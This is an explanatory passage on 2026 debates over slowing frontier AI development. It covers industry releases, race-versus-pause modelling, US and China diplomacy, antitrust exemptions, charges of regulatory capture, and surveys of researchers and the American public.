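Competitors kept releasing models through the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's September essay. Anthropic and OpenAI also continued to release frontier models. They explained that they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

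A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with a calculation. The commenter supposes that the transition has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and 60 percent if a less careful company does. If Anthropic stopped and the other company took over, the risk of the transition going badly would double from 20 to 40 percent.

The calculation depends on Anthropic being the more careful company, and staff at every company may believe theirs is the more careful one. It also leaves out the option of everyone slowing down. If a shared slowdown cut the risk to 10 percent, both companies would prefer it to racing, but each would still want proof that the other had slowed.

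The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of this problem from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. Under some conditions both pause, and under others both race. They may also both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up.

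The last case resembles what Amodei fears from China. He wants to prevent it by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would preserve the American lead during a slowdown. In the Leuven model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips. That would be a reason to share evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

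### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the September proposal within days. He called fear of AI a "hoax", said that whoever wins AI wins, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If winning matters that much, neither country has much reason to accept an agreement that could make it lose the lead.

His government has still taken some smaller steps. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

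Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese response to Amodei's essay was to dismiss it as a "Cold War playbook". He also quotes the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants the United States to widen its lead over the next three to five years while asking the industry to slow down. He argues that a bigger lead would give both countries more room to negotiate limits later. But Chinese officials could just as easily conclude that they should catch up before negotiating.

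Amodei suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, and working up to a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares the speed limit to the SALT treaties, which capped the number of American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but checking compliance with the speed limit would require inspectors inside data centres. As the New Indian Express article points out, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions.

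A full pause is the last and most ambitious stage of Amodei's plan for agreements with China, although he still opposes one. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Better inspections could resolve Amodei's objection if it is only that China would continue, but not if he would oppose even a universal pause because of the benefits of AI.

### Antitrust law and the charge of self-interest

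American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they supply. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have fewer products, and a court might treat the agreement as illegal even if both companies wanted more time for safety. Amodei has therefore asked the government for an exemption. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, by the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), advises companies on reducing the legal risk in the meantime. A company avoids the problem if it delays its own model without an agreement or obeys a law requiring everyone to wait.

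Critics suspect that the leading companies want such a law for their own benefit. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries usually get the regulation they want. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's latest proposals. He expects rules for frontier companies to favour those that can afford many lawyers, and objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators honest.

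In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, giving critics another argument. UA.News reports that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's November proposals, which leave room for stricter state laws and negligence claims, would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts that this is regulatory capture. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are largely wary of the industry.

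Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on its details. Suppose every frontier developer must pay $10 million a year for audits. That is 0.1 percent of a $10 billion budget but 10 percent of a $100 million one, so the rule favours big companies. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would instead hold back the company with the best model while others catch up. These effects would be the same whether Anthropic supported the rules for selfish or unselfish reasons.

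### What researchers and the public want

Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, including about 5 percent who preferred much slower progress, while 27 percent preferred the current speed and 38 percent preferred faster progress.

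The researchers answered in late 2023, when "current speed" meant something slower than it does now. Most people invited to take part did not reply, and each respondent saw only some of the questions. The question about speed assumed that any change would affect all projects, which left out competition between rivals, so someone could choose "slower" and still oppose a pause by one company or country.

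The American public is more cautious. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 US adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*. About 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for this position, and the survey's wording favors it, because few people will say they want something before it is safe and the question leaves out any drawbacks of waiting.

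Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) did ask about a tradeoff. About 80 percent of the more than 3,000 US adults surveyed said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This is better evidence that people would accept some delay, but data security is a much more familiar concern than superintelligence, and people can support rules without supporting a pause. More recently, Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

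These surveys measure opinion, not whether slower progress would be safer. Someone might want AI to slow down because they worry about their job or privacy, and a researcher who wants it to speed up might be thinking mainly of medicine. The surveys are more relevant to whether voters would support a slowdown, and to Häggström's demand for majority consent. But the polls of the public cover only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population.
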